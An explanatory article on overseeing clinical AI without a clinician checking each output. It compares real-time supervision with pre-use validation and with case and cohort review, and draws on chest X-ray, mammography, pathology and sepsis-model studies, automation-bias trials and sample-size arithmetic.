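# Human oversight of healthcare AI without real-time supervision: validation before use and periodic review afterwards

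## Oversight without a person checking each output

In human oversight of medical AI, a clinician usually checks each output before anyone acts on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis in The BMJ, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend this. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight more broadly, as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when needed to reduce the risks of using it. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. By that definition, a hospital also oversees a system when it tests the system before use or reviews its results afterwards.

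### One X-ray, three arrangements

A family doctor sends a woman for a chest X-ray because of a persistent cough. An AI system analyses the image and drafts a report that lists no abnormalities. A radiologist then checks the draft against the image and signs or rewrites it before the family doctor sees it. This is **real-time supervision**, in which a person checks each AI output and can change or stop it before it affects the patient. If the AI misses a small tumour but the radiologist sees it, the error does not harm the woman.

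Suppose instead that the hospital tests the system first and then lets it report normal X-rays alone. Before any patient's care depends on the system, specialists run it on several thousand of the hospital's own images and compare its answers with the best ones available, a process called **pre-use validation**. The testers can adjust the system, restrict it to certain patients or reject it. They cannot help the woman with the cough, who arrives after the test is over and whose X-ray no radiologist will see. ChestLink, a commercial system that issues final reports on X-rays it classes as normal, was tested in a related way. Before certification, it ran under supervision at pilot sites for more than a year and processed over 500,000 X-rays, according to MedImaging's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*.

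Now suppose the system reports alone, and a panel of radiologists checks a sample of its reports each month. If the sample includes the woman's X-ray, the panel finds the tumour and calls her back, some weeks late. This is **case review**, in which people check individual patients' records after the outputs have taken effect. They can change her treatment from then on, but they cannot undo the delay.

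The panel might also count how many of the patients the system declared normal were diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. This is **cohort review**, which measures error rates or health outcomes across a group. It can reveal a fault that no single record would show, such as a miss rate that doubled when the hospital bought a new X-ray machine. It mostly protects later patients, because any harm to the patients counted has often happened by the time the count is finished.

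Something close to the panel arrangement has existed for some years. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (2023) describes software that labelled 20% of X-rays as normal with high confidence and returned results in about seven seconds. Auditing radiologists found it had wrongly classed 36 X-rays as normal, or 0.77% of all those assessed, and considered none of the missed abnormalities clinically significant.

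Batch sign-off falls between real-time supervision and these later checks. The system works unattended, and its outputs are released only once a clinician approves them, perhaps hours later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Google, called g-AMIE. The system interviews a patient by text while a second AI component removes anything that amounts to individual medical advice. It then writes a case note and a draft message, which a primary care physician edits and releases, or sets aside in favour of a follow-up consultation. The physician can therefore still stop a wrong diagnosis. But nobody supervises the interview as it happens, so the physician has to notice from the transcript any question that the system failed to ask.

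In 60 simulated consultations with actors, g-AMIE and its supervising physicians together made better decisions than supervising physicians paired with nurse practitioners, physician assistants or early-career physicians who took the history instead. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the set-up did not match existing practice and probably understated how well the human clinicians perform.

Reviewers with many plausible drafts to check may also be tempted to approve them quickly. Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 simulation, which PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, according to the medical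 reference service epocrates. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

### Measuring whether the AI is right

Each of these checks compares the AI's outputs with a **reference standard**, the best available answer for judging whether an output is right. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial system for a year on 63,083 chest X-rays at five NHS hospital sites. The trial was silent, meaning that the people giving care did not see the system's outputs. The reference standard was the radiologists' own reports, which software sorted into normal and abnormal. The table scales the results to 1,000 X-rays, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

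| Per 1,000 X-rays | Report abnormal | Report normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: abnormal | 458 | 345 | 803 |
| AI: normal | 12 | 185 | 197 |
| Total | 470 | 530 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of truly abnormal X-rays that the AI flags (458 of 470, or 97%). **Specificity** is the share of truly normal X-rays that the AI passes as normal (185 of 530, or 35%). **Positive predictive value** is the share of the AI's flags that are correct (458 of 803, or 57%). **Negative predictive value** is the share of its "normal" verdicts that are correct (185 of 197, or 94%).

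If this system reported normal X-rays without human review, the danger would be abnormal X-rays that it called normal. Many of the apparent misses were errors in the reference standard. Storey and colleagues excluded 412 cases that the sorting software had mislabelled, and expert review of the remaining disagreements found 31 clinically significant misses. They report this as 0.05% of all X-rays, but it is about one in 400 of the 12,422 that the AI called normal, which nobody would read.

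Better reference standards exist, but they require more work or a longer wait. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* described a Danish test of ChestLink in which two chest radiologists judged each image and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's result. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used tissue analysis to confirm cancers and two years of normal follow-up to confirm their absence. That standard is far harder to dispute, but it takes two years to complete.

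The same mammography study shows why predictive values measured at one cancer rate do not apply at another. Roughly a fifth of the breasts in its image set had cancer, and at that rate about half of all positive decisions would be right. In ordinary screening, where Sossavi and colleagues assumed cancer in 0.6% of cases, fewer than 3% would be right. Equally skilled readers would recall more healthy women by mistake because there would be many more of them to screen.

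The study also estimates the AI's own sensitivity at 83.6%, with a 95% **confidence interval** of 76.1% to 91.2%. The interval reflects the uncertainty from testing a limited number of patients, and it is wide because there were only 95 cancers to find. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

### Why the signature may not be enough

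Workload is one reason not to have a person check every AI output, even though a radiologist who does so can catch a missed tumour before the report goes out. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. The specialist can accept the flag, which may mean a needless biopsy, or override it, which means more documentation, an explanation to the patient, and legal exposure if the AI was right. Repeated across a working day, these decisions add a lot of work for someone already short of time.

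Clinicians also know little about the AI systems they supervise. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a doctor cannot single-handedly inspect the training data, alter an update or detect a slow change in performance. Someone who sees one patient at a time would struggle to notice a miss rate slowly rising from 1% to 2%. The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in overseeing AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

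Another problem is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may grow less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

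A randomised trial in Pakistan tested this between June and August 2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to criticise AI output. They could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians were offered sound advice on every case, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

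Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The assessors did not know which group they were marking. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since this gap is an average over all cases, the loss on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

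However, the trial had no group working without AI. Some physicians in the flawed-advice group would have been wrong anyway, and only missed the help that the others received. To distinguish them from physicians misled by the advice, researchers need to know what each clinician thought without it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with AI estimates displayed. Wrong AI advice overturned a previously correct judgement at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an earlier review had found in other specialties. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. Overall, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

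Such figures are easy to misread, as a larger pathology study shows. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help, and the AI's answer was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong answer in 93 of those 120, but in 81 of the 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so only 12 went from right to wrong. The pathologists had been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120, which means the AI misled them in at least three in ten of the cases they had diagnosed correctly on their own. But AI help also turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones.

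Of the 120 AI errors, the pathologists reached a correct diagnosis in 26 and missed the other 94. Most of the missed cases were too hard for the pathologists as well as the AI, so more vigilance when signing the diagnosis would not have helped much. Later evidence, such as a second biopsy or the course of the disease, might help, and only a review after the event can use it.

Supervisors can also reject good advice. In the trial *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, human readers dismissed positive AI findings in some patients who later turned out to have cancer, though the investigators knew of only a few definite reader errors.

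### Symbolic reassurance, or bad design?

In a Lancet viewpoint of 6 June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the human in the loop works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection", in the words of the summary reproduced by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop*. They argue that AI can spread existing inequities at unprecedented scale, and that a lone, supposedly neutral reviewer will not see harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. They also say that clinicians work under constraints that rule out real scrutiny, and that in many poorer countries patient loads make constant human checking unrealistic and possibly dangerous.

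Their remedies include treating AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy the tools. The experiments above are relevant only to the point about clinicians' constraints. The points about inequity are, if anything, the stronger case for cohort review, because a harm concentrated in one group of patients shows up in counts but rarely in a single record.

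Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen locate the fault elsewhere. In a commentary that Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises, they agree that a clinician's presence alone is not meaningful oversight, but they hold that human judgement can protect patients under four conditions:

- knowledge of the system;
- time to assess its outputs;
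- authority to challenge its recommendations;
- practical ability to intervene.

Hospitals and developers, on this view, have to design these into the work from procurement onwards, and cannot leave them to individual vigilance.

Decent evidence shows that design affects how well people supervise. When Sossavi and colleagues told the second reader of a mammogram whether the first reader was an AI or a human, the second reader corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors, against 13.6% without that information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians partly wrong ChatGPT advice and showed half of them the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings came from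 three other language models, so part of the improvement in supervision came from using more AI.

Time is the hardest of the four conditions to meet. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians defer more to the AI when they see its suggestion before forming their own view. This suggests that a radiologist should read the X-ray before opening the AI's draft, a sensible safeguard that uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. A monthly panel needs the same four conditions, but only for a sample of cases, which a hospital can more plausibly manage.

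Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, do not think testing and later review are enough for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. They agree that long use of AI wears down the skills a supervisor needs, but they still want people to assess agents while they run. They argue that testers cannot list in advance everything an agent might do, and that a reviewer who sees only its outputs will miss some of its errors. This objection is weaker for software that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal, because the possible outputs are few and a later scan or biopsy can often show which were wrong.

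## Deciding whether a use can go without case-by-case checking

Software that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal is one of the easier candidates for use without real-time supervision. A hospital can judge other uses by asking six questions in the following order, since a bad enough answer to an early question may rule out the use.

1. How bad is an error? A missed lung cancer can kill, whereas a wrong postcode in a clinic letter usually costs someone a phone call.
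2. Can anyone reverse it? A patient can restart a tablet that software stopped by mistake, but a surgeon cannot undo an operation.
3. How soon would it show? An insulin overdose shows within hours. A missed tumour may take a year or more.
4. How many patients would a fault reach before anyone noticed?
5. Would a human checker catch the error?
6. What happens to patients if the hospital does not offer the service?

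Regulators sort uses too, the FDA along two axes of risk and the state of Utah into three classes.

A checker can also overrule correct answers, which complicates the fifth question. In a JAMA essay of August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians alone, adding a physician tends to make results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the essay draws on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing humans with AI improved results where the humans were stronger and worsened them where the AI was stronger. Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulated cases, and two of its authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Even so, a hospital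 that counts the errors its checkers catch should also count the errors they introduce.

The sixth question matters because prompt, careful human reporting is often unavailable. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* puts the share of NHS chest X-rays with a same-day report at 22% to 26%. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days. Some of those patients would have to wait until next month for any report if they did not get an unsupervised one today.

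### The exposure sum

The fourth question has a numerical answer, at least roughly:

**extra errors = outputs per day × rise in error rate × (detection delay + time to act)**

Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. Time to act is how long the hospital then takes to fix the system or switch it off.

Suppose a system produces 400 outputs a day, and a software update raises its error rate from 0.5% to 2%, adding 6 errors a day. If a panel reviews the results every 30 days and the hospital needs another week to act, the fault can last up to 37 days and cause up to 222 extra errors.

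A real-time checker who catches 60% of errors would still miss about 89 of the 222. The 60% is also hypothetical, but it is close to the share that the primary care physicians caught in the patient-message simulation.

More frequent review can limit errors about as well as a checker. With weekly reviews and a week to act, the fault lasts at most 14 days and causes up to 84 extra errors, slightly fewer than the checker lets through in 37 days. The figure for monthly review is also a worst case, since it assumes the fault starts just after a review. A fault that starts midway between monthly reviews would last 22 days and cause 132 extra errors.

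The real position is worse than the calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, the panel may miss the fault at the first review after it begins. If the panel reads only 100 of the month's 12,000 outputs, it has about a 13% chance of seeing no errors even at the 2% rate, and one or two errors might not alarm anyone. Second, the system was already making 2 errors a day before the fault, or 74 over the same 37 days. A checker would stop some of these but later review would not, so the hospital has to find the ordinary error rate acceptable before using the system without a checker.

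The number of sites matters as well. If ten hospitals of the same size install the same faulty update, the 222 becomes 2,220.

### A renewal, a rule-out and a note

A prescription renewal mostly repeats a decision a doctor has already made. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a survey of about 2,700 physicians, 55% named extending a current therapy as a suitable first setting for AI prescribing. But two-thirds valued their own autonomy above a model's effectiveness.

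The harm from a wrong renewal depends mostly on the drug. If the 222 errors are month-long renewals of a cholesterol tablet for people who no longer need it, most will do little harm. If they are renewals of a blood thinner for people whose kidneys have started to fail, some patients may bleed to death. A hospital could therefore let the system renew only drugs on a short list, for patients with recent blood tests, and send everything else to a prescriber. It could also limit each automatic renewal to 30 days, so that no single mistake lasts long.

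A cancer rule-out, in which the AI declares a screening image free of cancer, does badly on the first three questions. A missed cancer can be fatal, the lost time can't be recovered, and the patient goes home reassured. Suppose the system clears 400 mammograms a day and a fault raises the missed cancers from 2 to 5 per 10,000. The fault would cause about one extra missed cancer every eight days, or about 88 in total if the hospital learned of it only from cancers diagnosed over the next two years. Monthly re-reading would not reliably reveal the fault, since even experts who re-read all 12,000 images without error would find only about 2 missed cancers in a month without the fault and 6 in a month with it.

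The hospital needs to learn of problems before cancers reveal them. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that clears mammograms without a radiologist. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describes this as the first clearance for AI to close a breast screening case on its own. Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, and European programmes read each one twice, so the potential saving is large. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, the certification centres on a monitoring system that sets the cut-off at each site and tracks changes in mammography equipment and daily performance signals.

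*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) cites two of the best-known trials, in which AI cut human reading of mammograms by 44% and 46% with equivalent diagnostic performance. A radiologist remained accountable in both, so neither trial tested letting AI clear women without a human reading their mammograms.

Most single errors in a clinical note are trivial, and it looks like the safest of the three, but Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, warn that fluent AI text can contain unsupported information or leave out something critical. If a note omits a penicillin allergy, the omission may go unnoticed for years until another doctor relies on the record. No routine scan or blood test will expose the mistake in the meantime, so there is no obvious limit to how long it could go undetected.

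The clinician is also unusually well placed to check the note, because they were in the room, remember what the patient said and can read the draft in a minute or two. Case-by-case checking is therefore most worth keeping for this use, even though the typical error in a note is the mildest.

### Price, AMIA and the value of a clinician on the spot

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) divides the governance of medical AI among central bodies such as the FDA, the hospital, and the individual clinician in the room. Price argues that clinicians are given too much of this responsibility and that physicians are poorly prepared for it. Often no suitable clinician is available. Price told Michigan Law that a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check it.

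*Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* gives the example of LumineticsCore, a tool the FDA has already approved to diagnose diabetic eye disease autonomously.

As The Regulatory Review describes the proposal, regulators would evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work where medical expertise is scarce. Developers would test them with minimal help from clinicians, and experts would spot-check random samples once the systems were in use. Where clinicians do stay in the loop, Price wants hospitals to give them clear, limited roles. Explaining a result kindly to a patient, for example, is a separate job from verifying its accuracy.

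The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for specialists in health information, takes a different line. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions*, from 2026, divide human oversight into four loops:

- the design loop, in which clinicians and patients help to shape the tool;
- the clinical loop, in which someone at the point of care accepts, modifies or overrides its output;
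- the governance loop, in which an institution decides what to deploy and on what evidence;
- the learning loop, in which people monitor performance, audit accuracy and equity, and manage updates.

AMIA agrees that "a clinician reviews the output" is not a sufficient safeguard. But it wants ongoing human engagement at any point of care, and the highest level of regulatory scrutiny for systems that are fully autonomous or act directly on patient data alone. In the announcement of its policy forum, *Human Judgment in the Age of Clinical AI*, AMIA accepts that automation may sometimes be appropriate, but also calls contextual judgement under uncertainty healthcare's primary safety mechanism.

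Both sides want serious testing and monitoring, but they disagree about how much safety a clinician's check adds. AMIA notes that people generally regard clinician-mediated tools as lower risk. By the exposure sum, that is true if the clinician catches 60% of errors. If the clinician catches 10%, about 200 of the 222 extra errors get through, and regulators may have accepted weaker evidence for the tool because a human was supposed to be checking it.

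Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* alleges that manufacturers use the clinician in this way to push risk onto users and keep their products in a low-risk class. Hardian is a consultancy whose clients have included Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, so it has a commercial interest in autonomous products.

Spot-checking is the weak point of Price's proposal. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, calls the existing mechanisms for catching safety problems "deeply inadequate" and says that errors often go unnoticed. The small hospitals that most need AI to work without specialists are also the least able to run audits. Until someone pays for that monitoring, AMIA's demand for stricter regulation of autonomous systems seems right, and it is consistent with Price's proposal. AMIA's demand for a person at every point of care is harder to defend where the alternative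 is no care, or where the output is narrow enough to test thoroughly.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

Normal chest X-rays are one such case, and researchers have studied them more than most. The software only has to find a group of X-rays that it can classify as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest.

*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) shows how this works. The researchers ran a commercial system on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, scoring each image from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities. They subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100 to get a "normality" score, and treated an X-ray as normal if that score exceeded a cut-off. Three chest radiologists supplied the reference standard. The researchers compared the manufacturer's default cut-off with a conservative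 one, chosen so that 95% of X-rays with any abnormality would still go to radiologists.

| What the X-rays showed | AI called normal, conservative cut-off | AI called normal, default cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing abnormal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 314 | 753 |
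| Share of chest X-ray workload | 15% | 36% |

At the default cut-off, the system saves more than twice as much work as at the conservative one, but it misses seven times as many urgent findings. Even at the conservative setting, it missed a mass near the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that this happened because the system looks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. An abnormal X-ray can get a high normality score because its abnormality is not one of the ten on the list.

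In the 2023 study *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the Danish researcher Louis Plesner and colleagues tested software intended for autonomous reporting, using chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. The AI flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the original radiology reports. It missed one of 617 critical X-rays. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, that X-ray showed a subtle sign of pneumonia.

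These figures are impressive, but high sensitivity is easier to achieve when a system calls few X-rays normal. The AI called only 130 normal, and 10 of those (one in 13) were abnormal. The comparison with radiologists is also not quite fair, because a radiologist may deliberately leave a known or trivial abnormality out of a report.

A later Danish study looked at how serious the misses were. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes tests on 1,961 patients. With sensitivity held at 98% or more, the AI could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of unremarkable X-rays, depending on the cut-off, and missed fewer critical findings than the radiology reports did. But when the researchers set the AI to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists, its mistakes were on average worse for the patient. Plesner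 attributes this to radiologists interpreting an image in light of the clinical situation, which the AI does not do. A hospital that only requires an unsupervised system to match the human miss rate would therefore lower its standard of care.

Radiologists miss findings too. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes using AI to search 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. Radiologists confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, 25 of them lung nodules. That is about one in 700 X-rays, counting only the misses that the AI detected.

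Published figures for the work saved vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies and reported that a weighted average of 42.3% of X-rays were sorted autonomously. Their table lists 28% for the first Danish study and 53% for the Dutch study, but those are shares of the normal X-rays, equivalent to about 8% and 19% of all the X-rays analysed. The highest figure, 99.8%, comes from an Indian study in which the AI missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective, so Vasilev and colleagues' conclusion that such systems are ready for clinical practice looks premature as a general claim.

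For general hospitals, 8% to 20% is more realistic. Storey and colleagues' silent trial is at the top of that range. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022) cites a British result in the middle, with 15% cleared at an error rate of 0.33%. The share should be higher where most people are healthy, and Vasilev and colleagues report 54.8% for a large Russian programme of preventive X-rays. The share of reading time saved will be smaller than the share of X-rays cleared, because normal X-rays are the quickest to read.

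The silent trial also provides real figures for the exposure sum. Storey and colleagues' system called about 34 X-rays a day normal, with a clinically significant miss in roughly one in 400 of them. If a fault quadrupled that rate to one in 100, there would be about nine extra significant misses over the month between reviews and the week taken to act. Nine delayed diagnoses would be a serious harm, though a backlog of unread X-rays also delays diagnoses.

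That estimate depends on the monthly review taking place. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals normally find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' readings, which becomes impossible once radiologists stop reading the X-rays. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI classified as normal, since staff report too few device faults for a hospital to rely on those reports.

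Nash and colleagues observe that there is no agreed definition of "normal". An old scar may count as normal in one study and abnormal in another, which changes both the error rate and the work saved. Even a correct result can mislead, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear, and a radiologist who read the request might say so. A hospital could send every request that mentions such symptoms to a radiologist, but it would then save less time than it hoped.

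## Testing a system before any patient depends on it

Before a hospital lets software clear normal chest X-rays without a human reader, it must find out whether the software works on its own patients, with its own machines and computer systems. The hospital writes down what the system is for, which failures it will not accept, and what scores the system must reach. It then tests the system on past records, runs it on live data without using the results in care, and decides whether to use it. Many hospitals skip most of these steps. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that US health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without testing them locally.

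### Why a regulator's clearance is not enough

FDA clearance does not remove the need for a local test, because clearance does not always require a clinical study. About 97% of the AI devices on the FDA's list came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents on 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices, an explicit statement that there was none for 218, and no clear information either way for the other 180.

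Of the 505 devices with a study, 145 (29%) came with information by sex and 117 (23%) with information by age. The best count for race comes from *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Of the 691 devices it covers, all cleared by July 2023, only 17 had results broken down by race or ethnicity. Black patients made about two-thirds of the visits that Wong and colleagues studied at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Emory could learn almost nothing from these documents about how well most devices work for the majority of its patients. Reporting is improving. Of the devices cleared since 2021, 19% had some assessment of bias, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones.

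A missing figure does not show that a device works badly. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that devices with no information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled, but recalls are a rough guide to the quality of the AI. The recalls Lin and colleagues list include one for a faulty scanner lock and one for lubricating grease that left marks on head images.

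Evidence that patients do better is even scarcer. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they probably missed some that companies registered later. Lin and colleagues searched the medical literature by device and manufacturer name and found at least one published paper for 39% of devices.

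All of this matters more because results often don't carry over from one hospital to the next. A widely used sepsis model, discussed later, is one example.

### Writing down the use and the pass marks

A statement of intended use for the X-ray software might cover adults referred by family doctors and X-rayed on the hospital's two fixed machines. It might exclude children, intensive care patients and anyone whose request mentions coughing up blood. The list of unacceptable failures is usually short and could include a collapsed lung called normal, a report filed under the wrong patient, and a breakdown that nobody notices.

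Software that takes actions needs a longer statement. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose one for AI agents in drug development. It lists the data the agent may use, the actions it must never take and the points at which it must hand over to a person. They also rate risk by what an agent could do with its logins and network connections if its controls failed, and not only by what it is meant to do. Hospitals can easily apply the same idea. If software that renews prescriptions has a login that can also cancel them, the hospital should test it as software that can cancel prescriptions.

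The hospital should next set the pass marks, before anyone sees a result. A test produces dozens of numbers, and a team that wants the system can nearly always find some that look good. In the Dutch chest X-ray study, the software cleared 36% of the workload at its default cut-off. Someone who has already seen that result will find it easy to argue that the extra missed findings are tolerable.

For unsupervised use, the most important pass mark is the highest miss rate the hospital would accept in routine use. The hospital might also set limits on the miss rate in each large group of patients, the share of cases in which the system gives no result, and the time the system takes.

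### How many patients a test needs

Suppose the hospital expects a sensitivity near 90% and wants to know it to within 5 percentage points either way. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Setting the margin to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

***n* = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139**

All 139 people must have the condition, because sensitivity is calculated only from people who have it. If 5% of patients have the condition, the hospital needs about 139 / 0.05 = 2,780 patients to find that many. The table shows how the total grows as the condition gets rarer. The last row uses the 0.6% cancer rate that Sossavi and colleagues assumed for breast screening.

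| Share of patients with the condition | Patients needed for 139 cases | Days at 400 patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 695 | 2 |
| 5% | 2,780 | 7 |
| 1% | 13,900 | 35 |
| 0.6% | about 23,200 | 58 |

As a check, the same formula gives a margin of 7.4 points for the 95 cancers in that mammography study, close to the published interval.

Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many cases. A 5-point margin for a single group of patients also takes 139 cases from that group, so if the group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients and the condition is equally common in everyone, the test would require 27,800 people. By comparison, the median study in the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues read had 300 participants. If 5% of them had the condition and the manufacturer added no extra cases, the study would have 15 cases and a margin of about 15 points.

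A measured sensitivity of 90% on 139 cases also does not show that the true sensitivity is at least 90%, because it could be 85%. If 90% is the minimum, the lower end of the confidence interval should be at least 90%, so the system would have to score about 95% on the same number of cases.

Serious failures need a different sum, because the hospital hopes to see none at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

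**(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3**

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so ***p* ≈ 3/*n***. After 300 cases without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%.

At the conservative cut-off, the software in the Dutch study classified 314 X-rays as normal, and none had a critical finding. The true rate of missed critical findings could still be about one in 105. In a hospital where the software clears 34 X-rays a day, as in the British silent trial, that would mean one missed critical finding about every three days. The true rate is probably much lower, but 314 X-rays are too few to show that.

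Both calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble future patients. Five scans of the same child, for example, provide less evidence than one scan from each of five children.

### Past records and the Epic sepsis model

Testing on the hospital's own archive is the cheapest way to find out whether a developer's results hold for local patients and equipment. The outcomes are already known, including cancers that took two years to appear. Testers can add extra cases of a rare disease or from a small patient group, so they don't have to go through 23,200 mammograms to find 139 cancers. Sensitivity measured on such a selection is reliable if the chosen cases are typical, but predictive values will not apply in ordinary use, as in the mammography study.

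Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model on past patient records when hundreds of US hospitals were already using it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. The model, made by the medical records company Epic, scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), though it raised alerts in 6,971 of all stays (18%). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

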